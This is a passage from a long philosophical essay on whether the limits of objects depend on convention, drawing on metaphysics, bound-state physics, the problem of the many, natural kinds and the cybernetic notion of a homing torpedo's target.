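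Varzi asks whether every boundary is like the foot of Kilimanjaro. Surveyors may have to decide where the foot is, but it is less clear that they thereby decide whether there is a mountain. Everything above 1,800 metres belongs to the mountain on both surveys, and no survey could turn the surrounding plain into a summit. A realist might say that Kilimanjaro exists with a blurred edge, or that many overlapping mountains exist and each surveyor has picked one. A conventionalist must rule out both views to show that the mountain is conventional as well as its foot. Extending the argument to all objects takes a further step, which Tahko, replying to Varzi, opposes by appealing to physical kinds.

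### A lucky match

People believe in trees and dogs, but not in a "trog" made up of a tree trunk and a dog. The *debunking argument* starts from the causes of these beliefs, which Daniel Korman describes as arbitrary biological and cultural influences in the eyes of those who put the argument forward. It can run as follows:

1. We divide the world into trees and dogs because evolution and upbringing have inclined us to.
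2. We would have had the same inclination whether or not the particles in front of us made up a tree, provided that they had the same arrangement. Particles arranged like a tree stop a runner and bear fruit either way.
3. So if the objects we believe in are the ones that exist, that is luck.
4. We should not hold beliefs that could be true only by luck.

Theodore Sider raises a similar worry in a passage that Koslicki quotes in *The Threat of Thinking Things into Existence*. His example is the "incar", a word Eli Hirsch invented for an object that consists only of the parts of a car's history spent in a garage. People have a concept of cars but not, normally, of incars. Sider asks whether it would be a "cosmic accident" for reality to match our concepts so well if it contained cars but no incars.

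The debunking argument leads to doubt about trees and doesn't establish conventionalism. Conventionalism offers a way to avoid that doubt, because if the same practices produce both our beliefs and the objects, it is no accident that they match. Sider avoids it differently. He thinks that cars, incars and statues all exist and that people ignore the incars, so whatever way of dividing things up evolution had given us, we would have found objects to fit it. This implies that most people are wrong to deny that there are trogs. Since a very generous realism explains the match between beliefs and objects about as well as conventionalism does, the debunking argument gives no reason to prefer either.

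Korman defends ordinary beliefs against both, so he needs a different reply. Someone with his view would most naturally object to the second step. If particles arranged and joined in that way must make up a tree, then there is no possible situation in which the particles are there and the tree is not. But this reply uses one belief about trees to defend another, and the debunker was asking why anyone should trust such beliefs.

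### What choosing a word can do

Merricks's *Realism About Personal Identity Over Time* (2001) is about how people persist, but some of its arguments apply equally to mountains. Merricks points out that we could decide to use the sentence "Zeus exists" to mean that 1 + 1 = 2. The sentence would then be true, but there would still be no Zeus. In the same way, if people used "mountain" to mean "unicorn", the sentence "There are no mountains in Africa" would become true, but the land itself would not change.

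A conventionalist can agree, and reply that a carving is more than a relabelling. We can then fairly ask what else a carving does. Merricks discusses the ship of Theseus, whose planks people replaced one by one until no originals were left. Theseus's heirs claim the ship. Suppose there are many candidate ships, only some of which Theseus owned. A court may rule for the heirs, and that may settle which one everyone calls "the ship of Theseus". But the candidates all existed before the ruling, and each lasts as long as it does whatever the court decides. The fullest description of the case would list them all. A convention of this kind chooses among objects without creating any, so Merricks concludes that a view of this sort presupposes realism.

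Sidelle could say that a list of all the candidates is just another package, which some people prefer because it includes more. In comments on Sidelle's paper, Merricks objected that serious metaphysicians mean their theories to be about the further facts that Sidelle can't make sense of. Sidelle replied that he could then count those theories as false and keep the same descriptions without the claim about further facts.

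The ship still leaves the conventionalist with a difficult choice. Either a carving selects from candidate objects that exist independently of it, or it has to get objects out of stuff that contains none. Merricks thinks people find something like the second option plausible for nations. If a nation's existence amounts to nothing more than people, territory and conventions, whether today's Germany is the Germany of 1948 might be up to us. A mountain's existence would likewise have to amount to nothing more than rock and conventions, and it isn't obvious what the conventions would add to the rock.

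### Conventions need people

The American philosopher Crawford Elder objected that conventionalism about all objects is circular. Conventions exist only where there are people, and people are material objects. If no objects exist without conventions, then no people do either, but there can't be conventions until there are people.

Merricks finds a circularity objection of this kind compelling in the case of persons, but he prefers a different argument. If a fully functioning, conscious human organism exists, then one of us exists, whatever our conventions are. A conventionalist might answer that human organisms are conventional too. But then it would be odd to treat their evolutionary ancestors differently, and many of them lived before there were any conventions.

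Einheuser's framework helps with part of this. If extreme physicalists thought of everything around them only as microscopic particles, their carving, applied to the actual stuff, would yield no people. By our carving the physicalists are themselves people, so someone exists to have the convention. "Had our conventions been different, there would have been no people" can therefore be true without contradiction. The dates of the ancestors are not a problem either, because we judge the past by our own carving, and by that carving it contained plenty of organisms.

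But Elder's objection is about what depends on what, and the framework helps less with that. The practices that fix a carving have to be in the stuff before any carving applies to it. If practices need people, then people are in the stuff too, and at least one sort of object doesn't depend on convention. Otherwise, thinking and speaking must come before any thinker or speaker. Merricks reports that Derek Parfit accepted something like this. Sidelle mentions a similar idea when he discusses the argument from "I think" to "I exist", which is that perhaps thought can occur in some stuff, as conductivity does, without a subject that has it.

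That position is consistent, but it is a lot to accept in order to hold that mountains depend on our conventions, because "our conventions" could no longer ultimately mean the conventions of some people. Conventionalists can avoid this by making an exception for people, and perhaps for other organisms, but they then give up the claim that all objects depend on convention. Conventionalism about nations does not face this problem because, as Merricks says, nations are not the source of the conventions that create them.

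### Driftwood, tables and bonangles

If nobody had ever had a belief or an intention, there would have been no tables in Africa. This sentence is true in the ordinary way, judged by how we actually divide the world into objects, because nobody would have made or used any tables. The same sentence about mountains is true only on Einheuser's special understanding of it. Comparing the two helps separate the modest claim that artefacts depend on people from the claim that all objects do.

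Lynne Rudder Baker defended the modest claim. She called something an *intention-dependent object* if it could not exist in a world without beings that have beliefs, desires and intentions. Koslicki quotes her as saying that a great deal of reality depends on human activity, "though, of course, not all of it". Baker thought there may well be particles and biological kinds that nobody has a word for.

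Even the modest claim has critics. Dean Zimmerman doubted that anything new comes into existence when someone finds a conveniently shaped piece of driftwood, brushes it off and uses it as a coffee table. If something does, he wondered, why doesn't an inauguration create an object called the president of the United States? That object would be more than two hundred years old and would jump several feet whenever a new person took office.

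Baker replied that creating a table takes established practices of making and using tables, as well as thought. Given both, the driftwood can come to make up a table, a distinct object in the same place. She contrasted this with looking at a piece of driftwood, inventing the word "bonangle" and declaring the wood to be one. That would create nothing new, because we have no practices involving bonangles. By that standard, Midas could not create a new object just by having half a twig and some bark in mind when he touched the tree.

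Koslicki asks how practices can support some acts of creation and not others. Baker can't say that every new object needs an existing practice for its kind, because she accepted that people keep inventing new kinds of things, such as airliners and personal computers. An obvious difference is that the makers of the first personal computer assembled parts into something that worked, while the inventor of "bonangle" only spoke. If that is the difference, the case for tables rests mostly on manufacture and use, and less on convention than Baker's answer suggests.

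### Objects built from experience

In *The Phenomenal Construction of Ordinary Objects*, Smithson (2025) describes how objects could depend on minds without depending on convention. If thirty people visit Stonehenge, their experiences fit together as views of the same large grey stones from different sides. On his account, for a stone to exist is for actual and possible experiences to fit together in this way. A stone that nobody is looking at exists because of the experiences people would have if they looked. He assumes that an underlying physical reality causes the experiences, but the stones people see and touch are not part of that reality. If a demon caused the same experiences instead, the same stones would exist.

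Changing our conventions would not remove a mountain of this sort. Sloper climbers would still have the experiences of a long ascent and a wide view, and these would still fit together. Smithson writes, "Our choice does not make the object." We choose which of the things in front of us a word refers to. Someone who points towards a kangaroo and says "that" could mean the kangaroo, its surface or a momentary stage of it. A rule about when a later "that" refers to the same thing again decides between them. If the word still applies to the same thing after five minutes, it doesn't refer to a momentary stage. The rule makes "that" a word for the kangaroo, but kangaroos would last for five minutes without it.

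Smithson can therefore accept something like noAxioms's claim that minds construct objects without accepting that objects depend on language.

Smithson's argument is, as he acknowledges, only as good as *deflationism*, the view that we can answer many questions about what exists by reflecting on the rules for our words. On this view, anyone who understands the word "chair" and knows that there are particles arranged like a chair can conclude that there is a chair. Smithson proposes a similar rule for "that", which lets him go from having an experience as of a book to saying "That exists." Merricks's remark about Zeus suggests why someone might doubt this step, since a rule for using a sentence can make it true without supplying the object it seemed to be about. Smithson would answer that nobody is acquainted with Zeus, whereas even a demon's victim can attend to what experience presents and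 think about it.

Convention might still matter at a later point. Smithson asks whether there is also an object that is shaped like a book until a certain moment and like a bird afterwards, and he leaves two answers open. Perhaps such book-birds exist and people have no use for them, or perhaps different conceptual schemes divide the world differently, so that aliens who count two cups on a table as a third object, a "cup-cup", are neither right nor wrong. The second answer is close to conventionalism about which objects there are. Even so, the aliens could not find a cup-cup on an empty table, because their scheme would have no experiences of cups to group.

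## Molecules, clouds and organisms: whether physics marks where a thing ends

A water molecule looks less like a product of human convention than a mountain does. jkop appealed to the forces that bind its atoms, and noAxioms replied that Earth's gravity reaches as far as the Andromeda galaxy. noAxioms later imagined a device that reports the mass of whatever someone indicates. Aimed at the ground, it could report the mass of a molecule, a pebble, a hill or a tectonic plate. If gravitational pull were enough to make two things one, the reported mass would have to include the Moon's.

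### Pulling and holding

Things can attract each other without being bound together. McKenzie and Muller (2016), in *Bound States and the Special Composition Question*, propose that things make up a further object if and only if they interact and are in a common *bound state*, meaning that their total energy is negative. This total is the sum of their kinetic energy, which comes from motion and is never negative, and their potential energy, which comes from their attraction. Physicists set the potential energy at zero when the things are very far apart, and it falls further below zero as they come closer. If the total is negative, the things can't escape each other unless something supplies the missing energy.

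On McKenzie and Muller's proposal, a rock is part of one large object, the Earth with everything bound to it, unless the rock has enough energy to escape. A kilogram of rock at the Earth's surface has a potential energy of about −62.6 million joules. If someone fires it upwards at 10 kilometres a second, its kinetic energy is 50 million joules. Ignoring air resistance, its total energy is −12.6 million joules, so it will fall back and is still part of the larger object. At 12 kilometres a second, the total is +9.4 million joules, so it never returns and is no longer part of that object. Similarly, once a hydrogen atom's electron has enough energy to escape, the electron and nucleus no longer form an atom.

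This answers most of noAxioms's worry. Earth and a planet of the same mass in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, would be bound to each other only if their relative speed were below about a quarter of a millimetre a second, and it is probably hundreds of millions of times that. So the two planets don't make up an object, even though the pull between them never quite ends. Part of the worry may remain, because astronomers think that our galaxy and Andromeda are bound to each other. In that case both planets are parts of one enormous object, along with everything else in the two galaxies.

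### What heat can break

Inside ordinary matter, the energy to separate things comes mostly from heat. Chemists measure bond strength in kilojoules per mole (about 6 × 10²³ bonds). Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 350 kJ/mol, while breaking a hydrogen bond, the weak attraction between neighboring water molecules, takes about 20 kJ/mol. At room temperature, the typical thermal energy is about 2.5 kJ/mol.

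The hydrogen bond is therefore eight times as strong as a typical knock, which sounds safe. But some knocks are much harder than the typical one. The chance that a knock has enough energy to break a bond of strength *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*RT*), where *RT* is the thermal energy. At room temperature that is about 1 in 3,000 for the hydrogen bond and 1 in 10⁶¹ for the carbon bond. If each bond takes ten trillion knocks a second, they last about this long:

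| Temperature | Thermal energy | Hydrogen bond | Carbon–carbon bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| −223 °C | 0.4 kJ/mol | 2.5 years | far longer than the age of the universe |
| 25 °C | 2.5 kJ/mol | 0.3 billionths of a second | far longer than the age of the universe |
| 1,227 °C | 12.5 kJ/mol | less than a trillionth of a second | about 0.15 seconds |

These are rough estimates, and real water molecules switch from one hydrogen bond to another even faster. But suppose one person requires a bond to last a second before it makes two objects one, and another requires a century. At 25 °C they agree about both bonds. Heating the sample to 1,227 °C changes both their answers about the carbon bond, though their standards stay the same. At −223 °C they disagree about the hydrogen bond, so the choice of time scale can matter, but only within limits that the temperature sets.

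In DNA, strong bonds run along each of the two strands, while many weak attractions hold the strands together. At about 95 °C the strands separate, and each remains whole. The temperature determines whether there is one thing or two, and the strands would separate in a hot spring as well as in a laboratory.

### Too many bound objects

The test doesn't pick out one privileged size of object. Quarks bind into protons and neutrons, these bind into nuclei, and nuclei bind electrons to form atoms, which form molecules. McKenzie and Muller follow such a chain up to an Aston Martin. They count a quark as a direct part of a proton but only an indirect part of the atom, because the force that binds quarks together doesn't act on the atom's electrons.

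So when Midas touches a twig, an atom, a molecule, the twig, the branch and the tree all pass the test, because the atoms hold together in every case. The tree minus one leaf also seems to pass, even while the leaf is still attached, because the remaining atoms are bound to one another.

Calosi (2022), in *The Bound State Answer to the Special Composition Question*, objects that the test counts some things as objects that it shouldn't and excludes others that it should include. The front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey form no object by themselves, because they are not bound to each other, but they do form one together with the Earth, since both are bound to it. The test also implies that a deck of cards, a tea service, a flock of birds and a suit are not objects. McKenzie and Muller respond to the suit example by saying that only convention makes a jacket and trousers parts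 of one thing. Calosi thinks this needs an argument, since someone who buys a deck of cards seems to buy one thing. In effect, McKenzie and Muller hold a mixed view, in which physics determines whether the parts of a car form one thing and convention determines whether the parts of a suit do.

The arithmetic may make even more things objects than Calosi allows. Two stationary ten-tonne trees standing ten metres apart attract each other through gravity, so their total energy is about −0.0007 joules. Because that total is negative, the pair would be an object, and so would the jacket and trousers while they hang in a wardrobe. A natural repair is to treat gravity as the table treats chemical bonds, and ask whether the binding would survive the usual disturbances. Without the ground to hold the trees in place, a push of a millimetre a second would separate them for good. The repaired test depends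 on the surroundings as well as the things themselves, but still not on what anyone finds interesting.

Calosi reports a more encouraging result from Waechter and Ladyman, who defend a similar view. They claim that every ordinary composite object on the Swadesh list, a list of words with counterparts in virtually all languages, consists of bound states or chains of them. If they are right, the most widely shared vocabulary follows physical binding quite closely. But the list leaves out many ordinary objects, as Calosi says, so we can't conclude from it that all naming follows physical binding.

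McKenzie and Muller also recommend their test because it is sharp: energy is either below zero or not. The physicists Kohn and Majumdar found a case where that sharpness is lost. They modelled a gas of independent particles around an attractive spot. As the attraction grows, new bound states appear for single particles at definite strengths, but the properties of the whole gas change smoothly. They concluded that "bound state" has no sharp meaning for the gas as a whole. *The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory* (2023) argues that our most fundamental physics gives no exact way to say what the parts of a bound state are, though an approximate way may be good enough for chemistry. Neither result counts against treating the atom as a whole, and *Bound States as Emergent Quantum Structures* (2016) argues that a bound state's wholeness doesn't depend on what a physicist chooses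 to measure.

Physics also offers criteria other than binding for when things form a whole. *The Mereology of Thermodynamic Equilibrium* (2021) proposes that things make up an object when they are in thermal contact, because together they then have a single equilibrium state. A cup and the table under it would qualify, though the cup lifts off easily. Two photons can also be *entangled*, meaning that no description of each one separately captures the state of the pair, even while they fly apart with nothing binding them. Calosi suggests that physics may contain several kinds of whole. The difficulty seems to be that physics provides several conflicting tests for where objects end, whereas noAxioms said it provides none.

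### Falling and weighing

noAxioms noted that the speed of a fall might have provided another test. Galileo's original argument, in *Two New Sciences* (1638), involved a large stone that falls at a speed of eight and a small one that falls at four. If someone ties them together, the small stone should hold the large one back, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so it should fall at more than eight.

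The contradiction arises because the tied stones count as two things in one step and as one thing in the other. Someone who still believed that heavier things fall faster could avoid the contradiction by saying exactly when two stones become one.

Newton's laws explain why tying the stones together makes no difference. The Earth, with mass *M*, pulls on a body of mass *m* at distance *r* from its centre with a force of *GMm*/*r*², where *G* is a constant. The body's acceleration is the force divided by *m*, which is *GM*/*r*² and doesn't depend on the body's mass. In a vacuum, a twig, a branch and an oak therefore all fall at the same rate, so you can't tell which of them fell by timing the fall.

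Sufficiently precise scales could test whether things form a unit, even though equal fall rates can't. Things that lose energy by binding together weigh less than they did apart, because energy has mass. A helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than two separate protons and neutrons, and a hydrogen atom has about one part in 70 million less than a separate proton and electron. McKenzie and Muller cite this difference as a reason to regard an atom as more than a proton and an electron considered together.

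### One cloud or a million

Even a perfect test for binding would not settle where a cloud ends. David Lewis (2010), in *Many, but almost one*, describes a cloud as a swarm of water droplets that thins out towards the edge, until it is hard to say whether the outermost droplets belong to it. If only 20 droplets are doubtful, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, slightly different collections of droplets, each with about as good a claim as the others to be the cloud. If all of them are clouds, there are over a million where there seemed to be one, and if none of them is, there is no cloud there.

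This is the *problem of the many*. Peter Unger devised it, and it applies to people and cats as well as to clouds. Jones (2010) explains in *Too Many Cats* that Lewis changed it by bringing in the vagueness of the edge. After reading the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, noAxioms suggested that the conflict disappears if one accepts that there is a single cloud and anything less is only a portion of it. But that doesn't determine which collection is the whole and which are portions, since there is no clear last droplet.

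Philosophers have answered in several ways:

- There are no clouds, only droplets.
- There are millions of clouds, and people are wrong to count one.
- There is exactly one cloud, but nothing settles which collection it is.
- There are many clouds, but they overlap so much that people can properly count them as one.

Lewis defended the last two answers together. The first explains how there can be one cloud without a fact about which candidate it is. "There is one cloud" is true wherever the edge is reasonably drawn, so it is simply true. "This droplet is part of the cloud" is true on some reasonable drawings and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. The second answer relies on overlap. A cloud of one cubic kilometre might contain 10¹⁷ droplets, and two candidates that differ by a thousand of them share all but one part in 10¹⁴. López de Sa (2014), in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem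 of the many*, notes that Lewis meant the two answers to support each other. Both are open to challenge, and Weatherson (2003), in *Many Many Problems*, lists four published attacks on the first, including Neil McKinnon's charge that nobody can say which ways of drawing the edge are reasonable.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers haven't settled whether the solution should come from metaphysics, language or logic. This matters for conventionalism because, if the problem is about the word "cloud", people could settle it by agreeing that a cloud ends where there are fewer than ten droplets per cubic centimetre. But as with the foot of Kilimanjaro, they would not be choosing where the air reaches that number. People can agree on where to draw a vague edge, but that doesn't show that convention made the cloud.

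An atom's limits are vague in a different way. Its electrons have no outer surface, and chemists give hydrogen a radius of about 31 picometres (trillionths of a metre) when measuring bonds and about 120 when measuring how closely unbonded atoms pack. But it is clear which electron belongs to an isolated hydrogen atom, so we can know what a thing contains without knowing exactly how far it extends.

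### What makes a kind physical

The realist can also start from kinds instead of single objects. Gold is the standard example of a kind whose members share a microstructure. Every gold atom has 79 protons, while an atom with 78 is platinum and one with 80 is mercury. No agreement could place another element between gold and either of these. Yet a gold nugget in a quartz vein may trail off into specks, and it can be unclear which specks belong to the nugget, even though every atom is definitely gold or not gold.

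Even a substance's microstructure can leave us some choice about how to classify it. Tahko mentions isotopes, forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons, which we could arguably classify as different elements. Water made with the heavy isotope of hydrogen freezes at 3.8 °C and is poisonous in large quantities. It is partly up to us whether to call it water, although its freezing point doesn't depend on that choice.

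Living things of the same kind rarely share one defining feature. The American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that some kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because underlying causes maintain the cluster. Oaks have acorns, lobed leaves and hard wood because of common descent, interbreeding and the way oaks grow. An oak that never produces an acorn is still an oak. On this account, we should expect borderline members, and they don't make the kind any less real, because the causes that maintain the cluster don't depend on how anyone classifies things.

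John Dupré adds that several such groupings can overlap. English oaks and sessile oaks interbreed, so a biologist who defines species by interbreeding might count them as one species, while a biologist who defines species by form and habitat might count two. Both groupings reflect real facts about the trees. Tahko classes Dupré's view as modest conventionalism because biologists can choose among the groupings but don't invent the facts.

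Tahko himself wants at least some limits that don't depend on anyone's choice. One of his arguments is that a classification with no basis in the world would not predict much. Mendeleev left gaps in his table of elements and described what would fill them. He expected one missing element to have an atomic mass of about 72 and a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Germanium, discovered fifteen years later, has an atomic mass of 72.6 and a density of 5.3. A conventionalist can accept the predictions without accepting that the table matches reality, and Tahko admits that this position is hard to refute, but it makes Mendeleev's success look like astonishing luck. Tahko adds that aliens who perceived by sonar might arrange the elements quite differently, but we could in principle translate their table into ours.

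His other argument starts from the premise, which even an extreme conventionalist grants, that there are large objects of some sort. Large objects need stable atoms and molecules, which in turn need things that have exact properties, such as the electron's charge, by physical necessity. Something with merely conventional limits could not have such properties in its own right. Two electrons in Tahko's left hand have an exact total charge, but only because each electron has its own. So some things must have natural limits, and electrons and quarks are the best candidates.

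A conventionalist might reply that there are no electrons, only continuous stuff with a charge here and there. Tahko rightly answers that stuff with fixed variations is not shapeless dough, but he concedes that the world would then have natural *properties* without having electrons as natural objects. His argument is therefore strong against the view that the world has no structure but weaker as a proof that it contains objects. Einheuser's conventionalist, who already grants that the stuff limits what people can carve out of it, could accept that result.

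### Only living things

Peter van Inwagen thinks that holding together does not make parts into an object. Calosi quotes his example of two people who shake hands and become paralysed, so that neither can let go. Van Inwagen says that no new object has appeared and that the world has only become harder to rearrange. On his view, parts form an object only if they are caught up in a life, which rules out rocks and molecules as well as twigs.

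The account deals rather well with noAxioms's question of when a meal starts to count towards the eater's own mass. A daughter answered "when you swallow", but a swallowed marble arguably never becomes part of anyone. If parthood means being caught up in a life, the sugar in a cake becomes part of the eater but the marble doesn't. The sugar becomes part of the eater somewhere between the gut, the blood and the cell, at no exact moment. So an organism's limits can be imprecise even though no convention could make the marble part of it.

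A frozen cat is a harder case. If it isn't alive while frozen, it ceases to exist and then, perhaps, comes back when it thaws. Skowronski finds this implausible and reports that van Inwagen proposed an amendment, under which the properties of the parts and their relations can be enough for the cat to exist even when they are not active. But a frozen cat without activity looks much more like a rock, which raises the question of why rocks don't qualify. *Physical Composition by Bonding* (Husmann and Näger, 2018) keeps van Inwagen's organisms and adds objects held together by physical bonding, including atoms, molecules, rocks and tables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general risk for views like van Inwagen's, that the reasons for making an exception for organisms may apply to other ordinary objects.

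### Finding the coffee cup

So far the realist has assumed that someone can find the bound systems in the world by looking. Fields (2016), in *Building the Observer into the System*, argues that observation alone could never do this. To find a familiar coffee cup on a crowded desk, a person relies on its size, shape and colour staying the same, and can then notice that it has moved or is empty. If every feature could vary, nothing would identify the cup. Two people therefore need to agree beforehand on which features identify it, or they can't be sure they are talking about the same thing.

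Fields also imagines an observer whose only contact with the world is a measuring stick. The stick signals 1 when something a metre tall touches it and 0 when something of a different height does. The signals 1, 0, 1, 1 could come from one thing that changes height or from two things of fixed height, and more such signals would not settle which. A second instrument that detects shape only adds the choice of whether to identify things by shape or by height.

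Behind this lies a point about energy. If a physicist divides a system into parts *A* and *B*, its total energy function is

*H* = *H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*) + *H*(*AB*),

where the last term is the interaction between the parts. Moving the division changes the three terms but never the total, so an observer who deals only with the whole can't discover where the division lies. Fields treats the rest of the universe as a whole of this kind for each observer, and concludes that physics need not postulate external objects at all.

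But the separate terms matter to a realist. In a glass of water, a division between two molecules cuts across a bond of about 20 kJ/mol, while one between an oxygen atom and its hydrogen cuts across a bond of about 460 kJ/mol. Warmth alone keeps separating the molecules from each other but leaves nearly all of them whole. Fields would say that this is a hypothesis about the inside of the box, useful but never certain. That may be so, but the same is true of most of science, and failing to prove where the divisions are doesn't show that there aren't any. Fields also defines broadly what observers must have beforehand. It includes shared conceptual schemes, but also expectations inside a single observer, which no group need ever have adopted as a convention.

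### Better candidates for being meant

If the world contains natural divisions, they might help to settle what people are talking about. In the 1980s Lewis proposed that some candidate meanings for a word are more *eligible* than others because they are more natural. Roughly, a candidate is more natural the more simply one can define it in terms of the most basic properties of the world. Everything anyone has said about gold so far would still fit if "gold" meant gold until 2100 and tin afterwards. On Lewis's account the word means gold, partly because gold is far more natural than the gold-then-tin combination.

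The best interpretation of a word balances how natural each candidate is against what people say and do with the word. If only naturalness counted, nobody could talk about suits or fare zones, which are not very natural but which people clearly do talk about. Similarly, a person who says "twig" means the twig, even if the oak is more natural. Naturalness also doesn't always single out one candidate. The oak is probably more eligible than the oak minus one leaf, but the million candidates for the cloud are about equally natural.

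A critic can ask why naturalness should affect meaning at all, and a conventionalist will deny that the world ranks the candidates. Even if Lewis is right on both points, he has explained only what words and thoughts are about, and the pruning machine has no words or thoughts. An engineer could build it to cut whichever candidate is most strongly bound, but the engineer would then be choosing which physical difference matters, as the person at the dial of the heat ray does.

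## The homing torpedo: whether feedback fixes a target

The pruning machine makes its cut according to the engineer's rule and then stops, whereas a homing torpedo keeps correcting its course for minutes. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns after it, although nobody is steering. The torpedo therefore seems to have a target that doesn't depend on anyone's intent at the time or on any convention.

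Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued for roughly this view in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Their paper helped to found *cybernetics*, the study of control in machines and animals. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the field to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

The paper considers how an object changes its surroundings and how outside events change the object, and leaves its internal structure aside. Behaviour is *purposeful* if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. Rosenblueth and his co-authors admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and used examples to clarify it. People design roulette wheels to have no goal. A clock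 serves a purpose, but its hands don't move toward any final position. A gun can serve a purpose too, but it works just as well when someone fires it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target, by contrast, is "intrinsically purposeful".

Unlike the gun, the torpedo uses *negative feedback*. The size of its error at each moment controls what it does next, so signals from the goal hold back any movement that would go past it. A frog's strike at a fly works differently, because it is too fast for any signal from the fly to alter it once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted such strikes as purposeful, but they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the two remarks can be reconciled because a signal only has to set off the frog's strike, whereas signals keep correcting the torpedo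 until it arrives.

### How a torpedo steers by sound

A simple acoustic torpedo has two underwater microphones, called hydrophones, one on each side of its nose. It steers like this:

1. The ship's propellers churn up bubbles, which collapse noisily, and the sound spreads through the water.
2. If the ship is to the left of the torpedo's heading, the left hydrophone picks up a stronger sound, because the nose partly shields the right one.
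3. A circuit subtracts one signal from the other. The result shows which side the sound is on and roughly how far off course the torpedo is.
4. The circuit moves the rudder, and the torpedo turns left.
5. The turn makes the two signals more nearly equal, so the rudder swings back towards the middle.
6. If the ship changes course or a current pushes the torpedo aside, the signals become unequal again and the steps repeat.

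How well this works depends on how strongly the torpedo responds to an error. If *e* is the angle between its heading and the direction of the sound, and each correction turns the torpedo by *k* times that angle, the error after a correction is (1 − *k*) × *e*. The table starts from an error of 20 degrees, and a minus sign means the sound is now on the other side.

| Strength of response (*k*) | Start | After one correction | After two | After three |
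|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20° | 10° | 5° | 2.5° |
| 1.5 | 20° | −10° | 5° | −2.5° |
| 2.5 | 20° | −30° | 45° | −67.5° |

The error dies away if *k* is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the torpedo swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in an imaginary machine that chases a light. They compared it to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. From this, they suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback.

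### A stopped clock and a weighted wheel

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the American philosopher Taylor (1950) objected that the 1943 paper's definitions were far too broad. The paper had defined behaviour as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a still object would be behaving if the things around it moved. Nahas reports two more of Taylor's examples. If a clock happens to break down at midnight on 1 January, its hands stop in a definite relation to an event, the start of the year, so by these definitions the clock would have had a purpose. So would a weighted roulette wheel, since the weight makes it favour one final position.

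Requiring feedback seems to rule out the clock as a device with a target. If someone had set it back an hour that evening, nothing would have made it catch up before midnight, whereas a torpedo returns to its course after a wave knocks it ten degrees off. But the weighted wheel also recovers from a disturbance, at least if it is slightly tilted, because it rolls back to where it was after a small nudge.

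Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor objected to almost everything in the earlier paper. According to Nahas, they accommodated the wheel by adding a class of *passive* purposeful behaviour, in which the object doesn't supply the energy, and put weighted roulettes and compass needles in it. This is consistent, but it lets rather a lot of things count as purposeful. A marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl would presumably qualify as well, and few people would say that it has a target in the sense that a torpedo might.

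Taylor also argued that nobody can pick out the goal of a machine's behaviour without implicitly relying on human purposes. When a torpedo hits a ship, it reaches a definite relation to the hull, the propellers and the water around them. It also makes a loud noise and uses up its battery. The definition of a goal fits several of these results and gives no reason to prefer the one the navy wanted.

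Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted that a purpose must be recognizable "from the nature of the act", without speculation about what is inside the object. *The Things We Do* quotes their example of a car following a man, where either a human driver or a mechanism might be steering. An observer would see a pursuit in both cases. The example works well against the claim that only a mind can pursue anything, but it does less to answer Taylor's question about which goal is being pursued. If the car swings left when the man dodges left, it isn't following a lamp post. But the man's coat moves with him, so as long as he wears it, the car's path looks the same whether it is following the man or the coat.

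In a rejoinder, Taylor admitted that he owed readers his own account of purpose. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful when it comes from a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. A person's goal therefore depends on what they want, which they can know without watching their own movements. He allowed that such beliefs can be tacit. A man whose chair collapses believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. This makes the torpedo harder to exclude, because a critic might say that if sitting down is enough for a tacit belief about a chair, turning towards a noise is enough for a tacit belief about a ship. Taylor could answer that the man's belief also shows in other ways, such as his surprise when the chair collapses, whereas the torpedo only turns towards the noise.

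### Pipes behind a ship

In September 1943, German submarines began firing a new acoustic torpedo, the *Zaunkönig* ("wren"), at the warships escorting Atlantic convoys. The Allies responded by towing noise-makers behind the escorts. The British version was called Foxer and the Canadian one CAT. Both used metal pipes that banged together as water rushed past. The pipes were louder than the ship's propellers, so torpedoes tended to steer towards them instead.

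Escorts had a quieter defence as well. At low speed, their propellers made too little noise for the torpedo to follow. And because the torpedo could home on the submarine that had fired it, German captains had orders to dive and keep silent after firing. These cases pull apart things that normally go together:

| Situation | Ship | Turning propellers | Strongest sound at the torpedo | What the torpedo does |
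|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escort at 15 knots | there | at its stern | the propellers | turns towards the stern |
| Escort at 15 knots, towing pipes | there | at its stern | usually the pipes | turns towards the pipes |
| Escort drifting with engines stopped | there | none | too weak to matter | runs straight on |
| No escort, but the firing submarine nearby at speed | none | on the submarine | the submarine's propellers | turns towards the submarine |

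In the top row, the torpedo's path fits all three candidates. The middle of the ship is hard to tell from the propellers at first. On a 90-metre escort, they are about 45 metres apart, so their directions differ by less than one degree from three kilometres away, but by 24 degrees from 100 metres. The torpedo ignores the drifting escort, which rules out the ship as its target. The row with the towed pipes rules out the propellers. Only the column for the strongest sound matches what the torpedo does in every row.

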